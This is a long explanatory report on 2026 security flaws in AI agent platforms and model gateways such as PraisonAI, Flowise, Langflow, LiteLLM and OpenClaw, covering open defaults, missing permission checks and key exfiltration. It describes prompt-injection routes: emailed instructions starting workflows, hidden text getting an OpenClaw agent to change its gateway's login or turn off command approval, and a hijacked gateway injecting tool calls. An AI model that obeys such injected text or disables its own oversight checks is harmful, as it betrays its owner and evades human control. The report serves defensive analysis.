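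Suppose an accounts department's workflow looks up unpaid invoices and emails each customer a reminder. A stranger can run it as often as they like, sending every customer another reminder each time. The server also returns the workflow's result to them, which might include the customers' names and debts.

Clark writes that PraisonAI workflows commonly give agents tools for running code, changing files and sending web requests. A stranger couldn't choose the commands directly, but if the workflow read a shared inbox, they could presumably email instructions to that inbox and then start the workflow. This would be prompt injection without having to wait for the owner to run the agents.

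OSV rates the flaw 7.3 out of 10 for severity, with low impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Those ratings seem about right for the news summary but too low for the invoices.

### Sysdig's timeline

Sysdig runs monitoring systems on several cloud providers' networks to measure how soon attackers try a newly published flaw. Clark gives these times for 11 May 2026:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
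| --- | --- |
| 13:56:16 | GitHub publishes the advisory |
| 17:32:50 | a scanner makes contact and runs generic probes |
| 17:40:53 | the same address begins looking for PraisonAI and other agent software |
| 17:40:55 | it requests the list of agents without credentials |
| 17:41:32 | it requests the list again |

The first request aimed at the flaw came three hours and 44 minutes after the advisory. A scanner labeled "CVE-Detector/1.0" made two passes of about 70 requests each. It received the list of agents, which confirmed that the server had no working login, but Sysdig did not see it start a workflow.

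Clark calls this exploitation, though the scanner only checked for the flaw. He thinks it was recording vulnerable servers so that other tools could attack them later. That is plausible, but a security company counting exposed servers might behave the same way. The traffic all came from one address and doesn't show whether anyone misused a real operator's agents.

The flaw had also been public for longer than the timeline suggests. According to GCVE (2026), the official CVE record was published on 8 May at 13:35 UTC, and its title already described a PraisonAI server with authentication off by default. The scanner's author had about 76 hours from then. Clark tells operators to check their model bills from 11 May onwards, but 8 May would be a safer starting date. The server's logs won't help much, because a stranger's successful request looks the same as a legitimate one.

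The fixed version may have been missing from PyPI, the main download site for Python software, for at least five days after the advisory. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026) states that 4.6.33 was still the newest release there on 16 May. If so, operators had to close the port or move to the newer command instead.

### The same default in PraisonAI's deploy command

PraisonAI also has a command that generates an API server. It kept generating servers without a login until version 4.6.40 fixed the problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47393* (2026) lists this as a separate flaw. Authentication was off by default, so operators had to know to turn it on.

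OSV rates this flaw 9.8. It is no easier to exploit than the earlier one and scores higher only because its damage ratings are higher. According to the advisory, the generated server passes the caller's input to the agents, so a stranger could tell them what to do, which would justify the higher score. The advisory's claim that the quickstart produces a server open to the network is less certain, because the code it quotes listens on 127.0.0.1 unless the operator changes the address, as the sample configuration does.

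Since the command writes out a separate program, an upgrade presumably doesn't repair servers it generated earlier. Operators need to check those themselves.

In July, another PraisonAI component, AgentOS, turned out to lack authentication. *PraisonAI AgentOS < 1.7.3*, a listing from the security company Pentest-Tools, identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-61426 in versions before 1.7.3.

### Flowise: settings that ran as code

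Flowise is an open-source program for building agents by connecting blocks on a canvas. One block connects an agent to an outside MCP server, using settings such as an address and a key that the user enters as text. Flowise ran this text as JavaScript code instead of only reading it as data, according to GCVE's *GHSA-3GCM-F6QX-FF7P* (2025). Someone who put code in the settings could run commands and read files on the Flowise server. Flowise disclosed this flaw, CVE-2025-59528, in September 2025, and version 3.0.6 fixes it.

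Accounts differ on whether an attacker needed a credential. The advisory states that "only an API token is required", and its demonstration uses one. However, its severity rating is based on an attacker with no account, and SonicWall's *FlowiseAI Custom MCP Node Remote Code Execution (CVE-2025-59528)* describes the attackers as unauthenticated. The advisory's wording and demonstration are better evidence than the rating, so a normal installation probably did require a token. The score is weak evidence either way, because it would only drop from the published 10.0 to 9.9 if the rating were based on an attacker with an ordinary user account.

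The token may not have been hard to get. Intruder's *CVE-2025-58434* (2025) describes another flaw in Flowise 3.0.5 and earlier, which let anyone who knew a user's email address reset that user's password. An attacker could then take over the account and, presumably, get a token. Version 3.0.6 fixes this flaw too.

The affected versions are also unclear. The advisory lists only 3.0.5, while SonicWall lists versions from 2.2.7-patch.1 up to 3.0.6. SonicWall's wider range is safer for operators to use.

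In April 2026 the security company VulnCheck reported the first known exploitation of the settings flaw. VulnCheck's own monitoring network detected it, according to TechRadar's *Top open source AI platform Flowise hit by maximum-level security issue*. All the activity came from a single address on the satellite internet service Starlink, according to The Hacker News (2026).

VulnCheck also counted 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise instances that anyone on the internet could reach. SecurityWeek adds that it is unclear how many ran a vulnerable version, and by then the fix had been available for more than six months.

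Flowise's MCP block had another vulnerability in 2026, CVE-2026-40933. The block can start a local MCP server by running a command that the user supplies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Flowise Flaw Gives Attackers Full Server Control* reports that an attacker can hide a command in a shared workflow file, and the command runs as soon as a logged-in user imports the file. Flowise responded by restricting the permitted commands. Obsidian Security, which analysed the flaw, says attackers can get around the restriction, so even the latest version at the time remained vulnerable on self-hosted servers. Obsidian advises operators to switch the block to a network connection so that it can't start commands.

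### Intruder's scan

VulnCheck's count and decoys don't show how many Flowise owners had left the login off, but Intruder, a company that sells scans for exposed systems, published some figures on this in 2026. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes how Intruder's researchers searched the public logs of encryption certificates for host names that suggested AI tools. They found just over two million hosts with about one million exposed services, and checked whether several common programs required a login.

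| Program | What it does | Exposed | Open without a login | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowise | builds agents | over 2,650 | 92 | about 3.5% |
| Langflow | builds agents | over 300 | 25 | about 8% |
| Open WebUI | provides a chat page for models | over 12,000 | 24 | about 0.2% |
| Ollama | runs models on the owner's machine | over 5,200 | 1,652 | about 32% |

For Ollama, the researchers sent "Hello" to each server that listed a model and counted the replies. Marr compares the result with the 18% Cisco found in September 2025 and sees an upward trend, but two scans by different companies are weak evidence of a trend.

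The 92 Flowise instances seem to be the "over 90" open agent platforms in Intruder's shorter article. Some of their owners worked in government and finance. Flowise hid the stored passwords and keys from visitors, but visitors could still use the tools connected to those credentials, much as with the MCP servers that let callers use the server's own credentials.

Marr acknowledges that the method misses servers whose names don't indicate what they run, including many that owners reach by IP address alone. Intruder found about a fifth as many Flowise instances as VulnCheck. If the same 3.5% of VulnCheck's instances were open, the total would be roughly 400 to 500, but nobody knows whether the servers the method misses are better or worse protected.

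Intruder has a commercial reason to make the problem look large. Marr's article announces that the company's product will detect these exposures, and The Hacker News labels the shorter version a partner contribution. Marr also writes that AI infrastructure was more exposed and misconfigured than any other software the company had investigated, but gives no figures for the other software. That claim is too sweeping. The Ollama result is bad, but more than 96% of the Flowise instances and nearly all of the Open WebUI instances were not in the open group.

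### Langflow's repeated flaws

Langflow, another visual agent builder, had a similar problem before PraisonAI and Flowise did. Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025) describes an endpoint that was meant to check users' code but also ran it. Anyone could call this endpoint without logging in, even if the rest of the program required a login. According to GCVE, CISA confirmed on 5 May 2025 that attackers had exploited the flaw.

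More than a year later, attackers were still using the flaw to add Langflow servers to a botnet that floods other sites with traffic, as Cashdollar (2026), in *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets*, reports. By then they had newer flaws to choose from as well:

| Flaw | Who could exploit it | Fixed in | Reported attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-3248 | anyone who could reach the server | 1.3.0 | May 2025 and July 2026 |
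| CVE-2026-33017 | anyone who could reach the server | 1.9.0 | March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | any user with an account | 1.9.2 | June 2026 |

Sysdig saw attacks on CVE-2026-33017, a critical flaw in Langflow, within 20 hours of its advisory. The attackers had no published exploit and apparently worked from the advisory alone. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026), they took keys and credentials, which is much stronger evidence of harmful intent than the PraisonAI scan.

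CVE-2026-55255 let a user run another user's agent and so use the keys stored in it. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) describes one attacker who tried both of the 2026 flaws against the same server in a week. CVE-2026-55255 gives an attacker nothing extra on a server with one owner, but on a shared service it could expose other customers' keys.

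The attacks continued into the autumn. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 1 September that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-0768, another flaw that lets strangers run code. Another Pentest-Tools listing, *Langflow OSS <=1.12.2*, includes a further such flaw, CVE-2026-93674, published on 7 October. The flaw affects versions up to 1.12.2, and the listing links to a code change but names no fixed release. On 18 October, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit a critical Langflow flaw, possibly the same one.

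### Should an agent server start without a login?

None of these projects seems to have published a defence of its open defaults, but there is a reasonable case for them. Someone trying out agent software on a laptop wants to see it work within a few minutes, and a beginner may give up if the first screen asks for a token. A password also adds less protection if the program listens only on loopback. Similar reasoning supports optional authorisation in MCP.

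Some features have to work without a login. Langflow's CVE-2026-33017 was in a feature that lets owners publish an agent for anyone to use, such as a support chatbot. Aviral Srivastava, who found the flaw, pointed out that requiring a login would have broken the feature. He recommended that the public address run only the agent definition stored on the server and never one sent by the caller.

The need for quick trials doesn't justify PraisonAI's sample configuration, though, because a local trial doesn't need to listen on 0.0.0.0. Trial installations also don't always stay on laptops. Marr found servers that their owners clearly believed were internal, and Cashdollar writes that teams often put experimental tools such as Langflow on production networks without firewall protection.

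OpenClaw and mcp-pinot now refuse to start on a non-loopback address without a login. This rule would still allow such a trial. It would mainly inconvenience people who use containers, who would get an error even in a local test and might just turn the check off. Having the server generate a token on first start avoids most of this trouble, since the user only has to copy it once. OpenClaw changed its open default in January 2026 and later took this approach.

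Generating a token for local use too would be safer still. Paperclip, a program for managing agents, has a local mode that treats every loopback request as coming from an administrator. SC Media's *Paperclip authorization bug exploited, leads to control plane takeover* describes how a hostile web page could exploit this through DNS rebinding to run commands on a developer's machine.

Ruflo, another agent platform, released a fix that locked down its default settings within 24 hours of researchers disclosing a flaw on 30 June, according to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering*. The flaw, CVE-2026-59726, had let strangers run code and alter the agents' stored memory without a login. The fix doesn't undo changes to that memory, so owners of exposed servers also had to check for tampering.

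A rule that servers must not start without a credential would have prevented the PraisonAI flaws on public addresses, and probably most of the open Flowise instances that Intruder found. It would not have stopped an attacker with a Flowise token, or the Langflow attacks, because the vulnerable Langflow functions didn't require a login. Sysdig advises Langflow operators not to expose the server directly to the internet, according to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*. This is less convenient for remote workers, but it keeps strangers from reaching flaws that nobody has reported yet.

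## LiteLLM: a gateway with a login but missing permission checks

LiteLLM, an open-source model gateway from BerriAI, required callers to log in, unlike the vulnerable functions in PraisonAI and Langflow. But some of its administrative functions checked only that the caller had a valid key, not that the key belonged to an administrator. On 13 October 2026 the security company Check Point published details of two flaws that let any user of the gateway obtain an organisation's provider keys. One of the flaws also let the user take control of the server.

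### What a model gateway does

Suppose a company has 20 applications, each using models from three providers. Without a gateway, the company may have 60 provider keys spread over 20 sets of configuration files. If the bill doubles one month, somebody has to find out which application caused the increase.

With a model gateway, three provider keys are enough, and they stay on one server. Each application gets its own key, which works only at the gateway. The gateway then handles each request in four steps:

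1. It checks the application's key.
2. It checks that this key may use the requested model and has money left in its budget.
3. It attaches the provider's key and forwards the request.
4. It returns the response and logs the cost, and sometimes the text as well.

LiteLLM lets applications send every request in OpenAI's format, whichever provider handles it. Companies use it to avoid depending on one provider and to manage keys and costs centrally, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026).

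A provider key usually works from anywhere, so a thief who has one doesn't need the gateway. They can run up charges on the company's account until somebody cancels the key.

Press reports differ widely on how often LiteLLM is downloaded. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* gives 97 million downloads a month, while Infosecurity Magazine gives almost 100,000. The larger figure is much more likely, because the security firm Socket counts about 23 million a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so neither figure is a count of the organisations using it. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* points out that some companies run LiteLLM without having chosen to, because other products include it.

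### CVE-2026-35029: any user could change the configuration

LiteLLM gives each user a role. An administrator manages the gateway, while other users can send requests to models or, with a read-only account, just look at records. The function that changes the gateway's configuration should have been for administrators only, but it never checked the caller's role. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-35029* (2026), any logged-in user could:

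- change the gateway's settings and environment variables
- read files on the server
- replace an administrator's user name and password
- make the gateway run the user's own code

The last three follow from the first, because the administrator's login, the location of a file the gateway sends to browsers, and the code for some add-ons are all settings. An accountant with a read-only account for checking monthly spending could have taken over the server.

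LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.0, which requires the administrator role for this function. Several press reports give the version as 1.83.9, but *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), written by the people who run the company, confirms it was 1.83.0. Operators who couldn't upgrade had no setting they could change to protect themselves, and *PYSEC-2026-2597* (OSV, 2026) suggests only giving out fewer keys.

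Check Point reported two flaws, and ITPro and Cybernews call both critical. OSV rates this one 8.7 out of 10, which is "high" on the scale it uses, and TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives the other 5.3, or "medium".

A program can authenticate callers in one place, before a request reaches any function. Authorisation is harder to centralise because the check depends on the function, so developers often write a separate check for each one and can forget it. LiteLLM's developers forgot it at least twice more. One function let users test an MCP server before saving it, and ran whatever command the user supplied to start that server (CVE-2026-42271). Another ran code hidden in a prompt template that a user wanted to try out, according to Docker Scout's *GHSA-xqmj-j6mv-4862*. Version 1.83.7 fixes both. Perhaps the developers thought these features were harmless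 because they were for trying something out.

Even a permission check on each function may be too coarse. Before version 1.83.10, LiteLLM let users edit only their own account records but didn't restrict which fields they could change, so they could give themselves a different role (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2600* (2026)). Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* combines three flaws, probably including this one, to get from a default low-privilege account to running code on the server. Version 1.83.14-stable fixes all three.

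### CVE-2026-59823: sending the keys somewhere else

The second flaw allowed server-side request forgery in step 3 of the list above, where the gateway attaches the provider's key and forwards the request. A user could make the gateway send the request, with the key attached, to an address they chose. They could get the key this way without access to where the gateway stored it.

Clubic's *LiteLLM* dates the fixed version, 1.83.9, to 17 April. The table covers only Check Point's two flaws:

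| Caller | What the role should allow | What it allowed before 1.83.0 | What it allowed from 1.83.0 until 1.83.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stranger without a key | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| read-only user with a key | viewing records | full control of the server | sending provider keys to another server |
| ordinary user with a key | using approved models | full control of the server | sending provider keys to another server |
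| administrator | managing the gateway | full control of the server | full control of the server |

This flaw concerned outbound exposure, meaning where the gateway can send requests and which credentials it attaches to them. Operators usually think about inbound exposure, or who can send requests to the gateway. A gateway on a private network with no port open to the internet was still vulnerable if it could make outgoing connections to any address.

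The severity score of 5.3 looks low for a flaw that exposes provider keys. OSV scores a very similar flaw, CVE-2026-84377, at 6.5 and rates the loss of confidentiality as high.

An operator who read the October news and upgraded only to 1.83.9 would still have been vulnerable to that similar flaw. LiteLLM had fixed an earlier version of it in 2024, in release 1.44.8, but on 2 September 2026 OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) recorded that any logged-in user could again redirect a request meant for a provider, along with its credentials. The fixes are in versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2, which belong to separate release lines. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377* describes a patch that applies the same checks to every part of a request, which suggests that the older checks covered only some of the places where a user could put an address.

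SentinelOne also recommends a firewall that lets the gateway connect only to approved providers. This seems the better protection, because it works even if the developers have missed another place where an attacker can supply an address. It protects less if the operator approves a large cloud company's whole address range, because an attacker can rent a server in that range.

### Flaws that needed no account

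Check Point's flaws required a valid key, but strangers had other ways in during 2026.

CVE-2026-42208 was an SQL injection flaw in the code that checked keys. In an SQL injection, a database runs part of a caller's text as a command, so an unauthenticated caller could reach the database through the login check. LiteLLM lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected and 1.83.7 as fixed. How much the caller could get depended on the database's permissions and contents.

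CVE-2026-59822 affected the part of LiteLLM that passes tool calls to MCP servers. Some of those servers handle their own logins through OAuth, so when a caller's key failed LiteLLM's check, the gateway could treat it as a token for the MCP server. CyberExperts explains that the gateway then replaced the failed login with an empty user record and continued processing the request. A stranger with a made-up token could reach the connected tools. Version 1.84.0 allows this fallback only for MCP servers that use OAuth, and refuses the request if it can't determine whether the server uses OAuth.

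A third flaw, CVE-2026-48710 or "BadHost", came from Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM is built on. An attacker could bypass the login by altering the `Host` header, though LiteLLM says three conditions had to hold. Researchers at the security firm Horizon3.ai combined it with CVE-2026-42271, the flaw in the MCP test function that ran users' commands, and could then run commands without a key. In April, LiteLLM had told users that a closely related flaw in those test functions was "not exploitable by unauthenticated users". That was true only until someone found a way around the login, so a missing permission check can be urgent even if every user is a trusted colleague.

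Operators need version 1.84.0, which LiteLLM lists as the fix for the bypass, even though Help Net Security reports that 1.83.7 updated Starlette.

Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that Wiz found nearly one in ten public LiteLLM instances still accepted the default key, so attackers could get into them without exploiting a flaw.

### What attackers have used

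There is better evidence that attackers have exploited these other flaws than Check Point's two. CISA confirmed on 8 June that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-42271, but it gave no details, and it isn't clear whether the attackers also used BadHost. CISA added CVE-2026-59822 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September, according to CyberExperts. Security Affairs reported that attackers exploited CVE-2026-42208 within 36 hours of its disclosure.

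The evidence of attacks on CVE-2026-35029 comes from decoys. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administrative functions between February and June, including about 1,000 to the function that changes the configuration. Zenity Labs writes that attackers are abusing the flaw to take over servers. The counts show that people tried the function, but on a real gateway they would also have needed a valid key.

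Zenity Labs has also seen attempts to redirect a gateway's outgoing requests and collect the keys. *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* links these attempts to the flaw from 2024. Most used a variant outside the function that the 2024 patch protected. No public report seems to describe an attack on CVE-2026-59823 itself.

### Does a central gateway solve the exposure problem?

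Vendors market gateways as the solution to uncontrolled agents. LiteLLM advertises "one control plane" that covers models, agents and MCP servers, identifies who started each request, applies that person's permissions and charges the right budget.

This makes sense because twenty teams that each write their own login code will make more mistakes than one team that does it properly. If an application's key leaks, the operator can cancel that key without disturbing the other 19, and until then the budget limits the loss. If a stranger kept starting the PraisonAI news workflow from the earlier example, the runs would stop when the budget ran out, and the logs would show which application was responsible. A widely used gateway also gets more scrutiny than home-made code. After an attack in March, LiteLLM hired the security firm Veria Labs for an audit and began paying outside researchers to report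 flaws.

But a model gateway sits between the agent and the model provider, so it doesn't stop a stranger from reaching an open agent server. In the PraisonAI example, the agent would send its requests with a valid gateway key, and the gateway would normally accept them. A budget would limit the cost of the news summaries but do little to protect the invoice workflow, where a few cheap runs are enough to send every customer unwanted reminders. Only a login on the agent server would have stopped that. LiteLLM's agent and MCP gateways can also sit in front of those servers, but CVE-2026-59822 was a way to bypass that kind of protection.

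A gateway also changes how much a single leak exposes. Suppose each of the 20 applications has a 2% chance of leaking its key in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If every application has its own provider keys, a leak exposes only that application's keys. If they share a gateway whose permissions work, a leak exposes only one limited budget. But with CVE-2026-35029 unpatched, any leaked key could open the whole gateway, so the company would have about a 33% chance of losing every provider key at once. The argument for a gateway therefore depends on working permission checks, which LiteLLM repeatedly got wrong.

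Logs can also expose credentials. In March, LiteLLM disclosed that its spending logs could contain users' keys in readable form if an operator had set up a certain kind of custom filter. On 21 October, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, through the project's release system. The company first said it believed the attackers had entered its internal gateway, which was open to the internet, and found employees' GitHub tokens in the logs. It later said parts of its early account were inaccurate or incomplete, so these details may be wrong, but it had already observed that responses from the coding agent Claude Code sometimes contained such tokens.

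Someone who takes over a gateway can also attack the agents that use it. Obsidian Security demonstrated this with Claude Code. The gateway carries the model's responses back to the agent, so the attacker can add a tool call to a response. The agent has no easy way to tell this call from one the model produced, and may run it on a developer's machine.

*When the AI Gateway Becomes the Blast Radius*, published by the access-control company Permit.io, argues that teams are wrong to treat gateways as routine infrastructure. Permit.io also has a commercial interest, but the LiteLLM flaws support its point. A gateway is still a reasonable choice for a company with many applications and someone to keep it patched. For a small team with one agent and one provider key, it adds little besides another server to defend.

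Patching in time is difficult because attackers can study a fix as soon as it is published. LiteLLM plans to release fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry first and publish them later. This would give organisations with access to the registry a head start, but everyone else would keep running the vulnerable version without knowing it.

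## When the agent can change its own gateway's settings

LiteLLM's missing permission check let any user change the gateway's configuration. OpenClaw's developers deliberately gave their agent a tool for changing its gateway's configuration, but tried to stop it from changing sensitive settings. Until late April 2026 they had missed many of those settings, so a stranger could get the agent to change one by hiding an instruction in an email or a web page.

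### Why an agent has such a tool

Suppose the owner is on a train and notices her agent replying to every message in a family group chat. She could log in to her machine at home, edit the configuration file and restart the gateway. If the agent has a configuration tool, she can instead ask it over Telegram to reply only when someone mentions it, and the agent makes the change.

According to an older version of OpenClaw's documentation, the agent could use the tool to look up one part of the configuration, change part of it, replace all of it, or update the program. OpenClaw gave the tool only to the owner, so a stranger who messaged the agent couldn't use it.

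That restriction doesn't stop prompt injection. Wang and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks for a summary of a web page with hidden instructions in it. The agent then reads a stranger's text while it has access to all the owner's tools.

Prompt injection normally works only while the model keeps following the injected text. Wang and colleagues describe how such text can also enter an agent's long-term memory and influence later tasks, but the model still has to act on it each time. An attacker needs to fool the model only once to change a gateway setting. The gateway then applies the new setting to every conversation, including after a restart, and switching to a more careful model doesn't undo it.

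Some of these settings control who can connect to the gateway and where it sends data, so prompt injection can become a network problem. If an instruction injected through an email changed where the gateway sends its activity reports, the reports could keep going to a stranger's server long after the owner deleted the email. If the instruction weakened the login, someone who could previously only email the owner might be able to connect to the gateway directly.

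### The list that fell behind

OpenClaw's developers protected sensitive settings with a denylist, so the tool could change any setting that wasn't on it. The older documentation names only two settings that the tool couldn't change, both concerning how the agent runs commands.

The project repaired this protection three times in about a month. Before version 2026.3.28, an agent could turn off the requirement for a person to approve its commands, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41349* (2026). A CISA assessment dated 24 April, included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-41349* (2026), lists exploitation as "none".

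The list was still too short in April. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) names several kinds of settings it had missed:

- the rules for the sandbox
- which plug-ins are on
- the gateway's login and encryption
- the MCP servers it connects to
- the protections against server-side request forgery
- the limits on access to files

Version 2026.4.20 added these to the list. It also closed two indirect routes to settings: overrides for individual agents and changes to single entries in a longer list. The documentation mentions that the tool also had to recognise earlier names for the two command settings. A forbidden list has to cover every name a setting can have and every place it can appear.

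The third repair came in version 2026.4.23. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) explains that the developers had maintained the list by hand and that it had not kept up with the configuration schema, which defines all the settings the program accepts. An agent could still change settings that affected how commands ran, which proxy the gateway used, where it forwarded credentials, and which addresses received its telemetry (automatic reports on its activity). The agent could also change some of the operator's own policy controls.

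The flaw affects all versions before 2026.4.23. OSV's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-45006* (2026), also lists six test releases of 2026.4.23 as affected. Its list of individual versions omits 2026.4.20, but its affected range includes that version, so operators should go by the range.

OSV rates this flaw 8.8 out of 10 ("high") but gave the very similar one from three versions earlier 6.0 ("medium"). Part of the gap is because the scores use different versions of the scale. But the lower score was also calculated as if no data would leak, which is hard to reconcile with a flaw that let an agent change the gateway's login. The later advisory justifies its rating better, explaining that only the owner can use the tool, but OpenClaw's security model doesn't treat the agent's model as trustworthy, and this guard was the boundary between the owner and the model.

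### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

With an allowlist, the tool can change only the settings on the list. It rejects changes to all others, including any new settings that developers add later.

Suppose a program has 100 settings, 20 of them sensitive. A list that forbids changes to those 20 leaves the agent free to change the other 80. A list that permits changes only to the 80 harmless settings has the same effect at first.

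Over the next year the developers add 30 settings, of which 6 are sensitive, and nobody updates either list. The agent can now change 110 settings under the forbidden list, including the 6 sensitive ones, but still only the original 80 under the permitted list. The last column of the table shows a permitted list with only 10 settings.

| | Forbidden list of 20 | Permitted list of 80 | Permitted list of 10 |
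| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settings the agent can change at first | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| After 30 additions | 110 | 80 | 10 |
| Sensitive settings it can change | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless settings it can't change | 0 | 24 | 94 |

The drawback of the permitted list is that the agent can't change 24 harmless settings until someone adds them. Users will notice those omissions and complain, but nobody is likely to complain that the agent can change a sensitive setting, so a gap in a forbidden list can last until an attacker or a researcher finds it.

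Fairly careful developers would have the same trouble. If they remember to list a new sensitive setting 90% of the time, the chance that a forbidden list misses at least one of the six is about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). If they forgot as often with a permitted list, they would block two or three of the 24 new harmless settings.

A permitted list can still be wrong if a developer adds a setting that looks harmless but isn't. However, adding it is a deliberate change that a colleague can review. With a forbidden list, the mistake is failing to add a dangerous setting, so there is no change to the list for a colleague to review.

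### The fix, and what it could not cover

Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones. The agent could change only a few prompt and model settings and the settings that control whether it waits for a mention in a group chat, so the owner on the train could still have fixed her family chat. The tool refused any other change without sending it to the gateway.

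By late October 2026, the project had restricted the gateway tool further. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the tool can read settings and start updates that the owner requests, but it can't change the configuration. To change a setting, the agent has to use a separate tool, which turns the request into one of a fixed set of operations and checks the permissions of the current run. A person has to approve changes in restricted runs, but permitted changes go through without a prompt in runs with full access, including those that have it by default. In those runs, an injected instruction could lead to a permitted change that the owner never sees, so the protection depends mainly on which operations the developers permit.

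For any agent that handles untrusted content, OpenClaw also advises operators to withhold the gateway tool and the tools for scheduling jobs and for starting or messaging other agent sessions. Scheduled jobs carry a risk similar to that of changed settings because they keep running after the conversation ends.

An agent that can run any command, as OpenClaw's can by default, could presumably also bypass the guard on the configuration tool by editing the settings file directly. OpenClaw warns that broad file access can expose its configuration to the agent's file tools, and it offers an optional setting that confines those tools to a working folder. The three repairs therefore helped most when owners had already restricted commands and file access, since under the default settings they closed only one of several routes to the settings file.

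### What 470 advisories show about the gateway

The configuration tool is one of many places where researchers have found flaws in OpenClaw. Suwansathit and colleagues studied 470 advisories to see whether the flaws had a common cause. They sorted the advisories into ten categories by the part of the program an attacker would reach, then related each category to six stages of an attack, from first access to final damage. For selected cases, they also compared the code before and after the fix.

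Of the 121 advisories for the gateway's network interface (25.7% of the total), seven are critical and 47 are high severity. The study also covers an earlier set of 190 advisories from February, in which the largest category was the policy that decides which commands the agent may run.

| Part of OpenClaw | February (190) | April (470) | Among the 280 added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway's network interface | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) | 81 (28.9%) |
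| Chat-app adapters | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) | 84 (30.0%) |
| Command policy | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) | 31 (11.1%) |

The rise in the gateway's share of advisories doesn't mean that the gateway got worse. Suwansathit and colleagues write that more researchers had joined by March and that the project had become better at handling reports, and the new researchers may have looked more at the gateway and the chat apps. The number of advisories also depends on how people file them, since one mistake repeated in ten adapters can produce ten advisories. A fair comparison of the parts would require the hours researchers spent on each, or at least the amount of code in each, and the study gives neither.

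The detailed section on the gateway still uses the February count of 40 advisories, 13 of them rated high. The section on chat apps also uses the February count, 35, instead of April's 119. The April totals are useful for the overall distribution, but the explanations of what went wrong seem to be based largely on the February cases.

### A gateway address in a tool call

The study's main example of flaws that combine starts with OpenClaw not checking which gateway its tools connect to. Some of these tools connect to the gateway as clients, and a tool call could specify the gateway's address, presumably for owners whose gateway runs on another machine. A client sends its token when it connects, so if injected text got the agent to make a tool call with an attacker's address, the attacker's server would receive the token. CVE-2026-25253 leaked the token in much the same way, but through a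 link in the owner's browser.

A user logged in to the gateway could also change the list of approved commands on a connected machine, through a function that should not have allowed it. An attacker with the stolen token could add their own command to the list and run it there.

The first flaw leaks a token but doesn't run anything, and the second runs commands only for someone who already has a token. By combining them, a stranger can use a piece of text to run a command on the owner's machine.

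The official records support only part of this account. OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026), the advisory for the address flaw, rates it 7.6, or "high", and doesn't mention the token. It describes a milder problem, in which the host tries to connect to places it shouldn't and a caller might learn which internal machines respond. The study is probably right about the token, because it is based on the code and a later advisory describes the same kind of leak. But it cites the wrong advisory for this step, OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), which is about the browser flaw.

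Suwansathit and colleagues also describe the chain as a combination of moderate and high flaws. But OSV's *CVE-2026-28466* (2026) rates the approval flaw alone 9.4, or "critical". The chain still adds to the risk, because that rating assumes valid credentials, which the first flaw can give an attacker.

The study calls the result "unauthenticated", which is true in that the attacker starts without an account. The attacker would still need to get the agent to read their text and then connect to the gateway. As with CVE-2026-25253, a stolen token alone would not be enough to reach a gateway on loopback. Device pairing, which the study doesn't discuss, would probably have been another obstacle for a remote attacker.

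Version 2026.2.14 fixes both flaws by limiting tool calls to the gateway's own port on loopback or the remote address the operator has configured. This list of permitted addresses didn't cover every path, however. According to GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), the function that forwards message actions, such as sending a reply, could still send the gateway's credentials to a loopback address that the model supplied. This flaw is less serious because an attacker would have needed a program listening on the same machine, and GitLab rates it 5.5. Version 2026.5.2 fixes it.

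### Are scattered checks the cause?

Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's main weakness is structural. Each part of the program applies its own trust rules, and no single check covers the whole path from the model's tool call to the command that runs. They argue that fixing one part at a time can't stop attacks that combine several, and recommend a common policy check between the parts.

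The study's best evidence comes from the chat-app adapters. Thirteen advisories describe adapters that checked the owner's list of approved people against a name the sender could change. In Nextcloud Talk, a stranger could set their display name to "alice" and pass as the Alice on the owner's list. The Telegram adapter accepted usernames, which one person can give up and another can then claim. Developers of separate adapters made the same mistake, and an automated test for the Telegram adapter even confirmed that matching by username worked. The fix reversed the test, so it now passes only if the adapter blocks the message. The exceptions for loopback webhooks followed the same pattern. As the study argues, a single shared function for identifying senders would very likely have prevented most of the thirteen.

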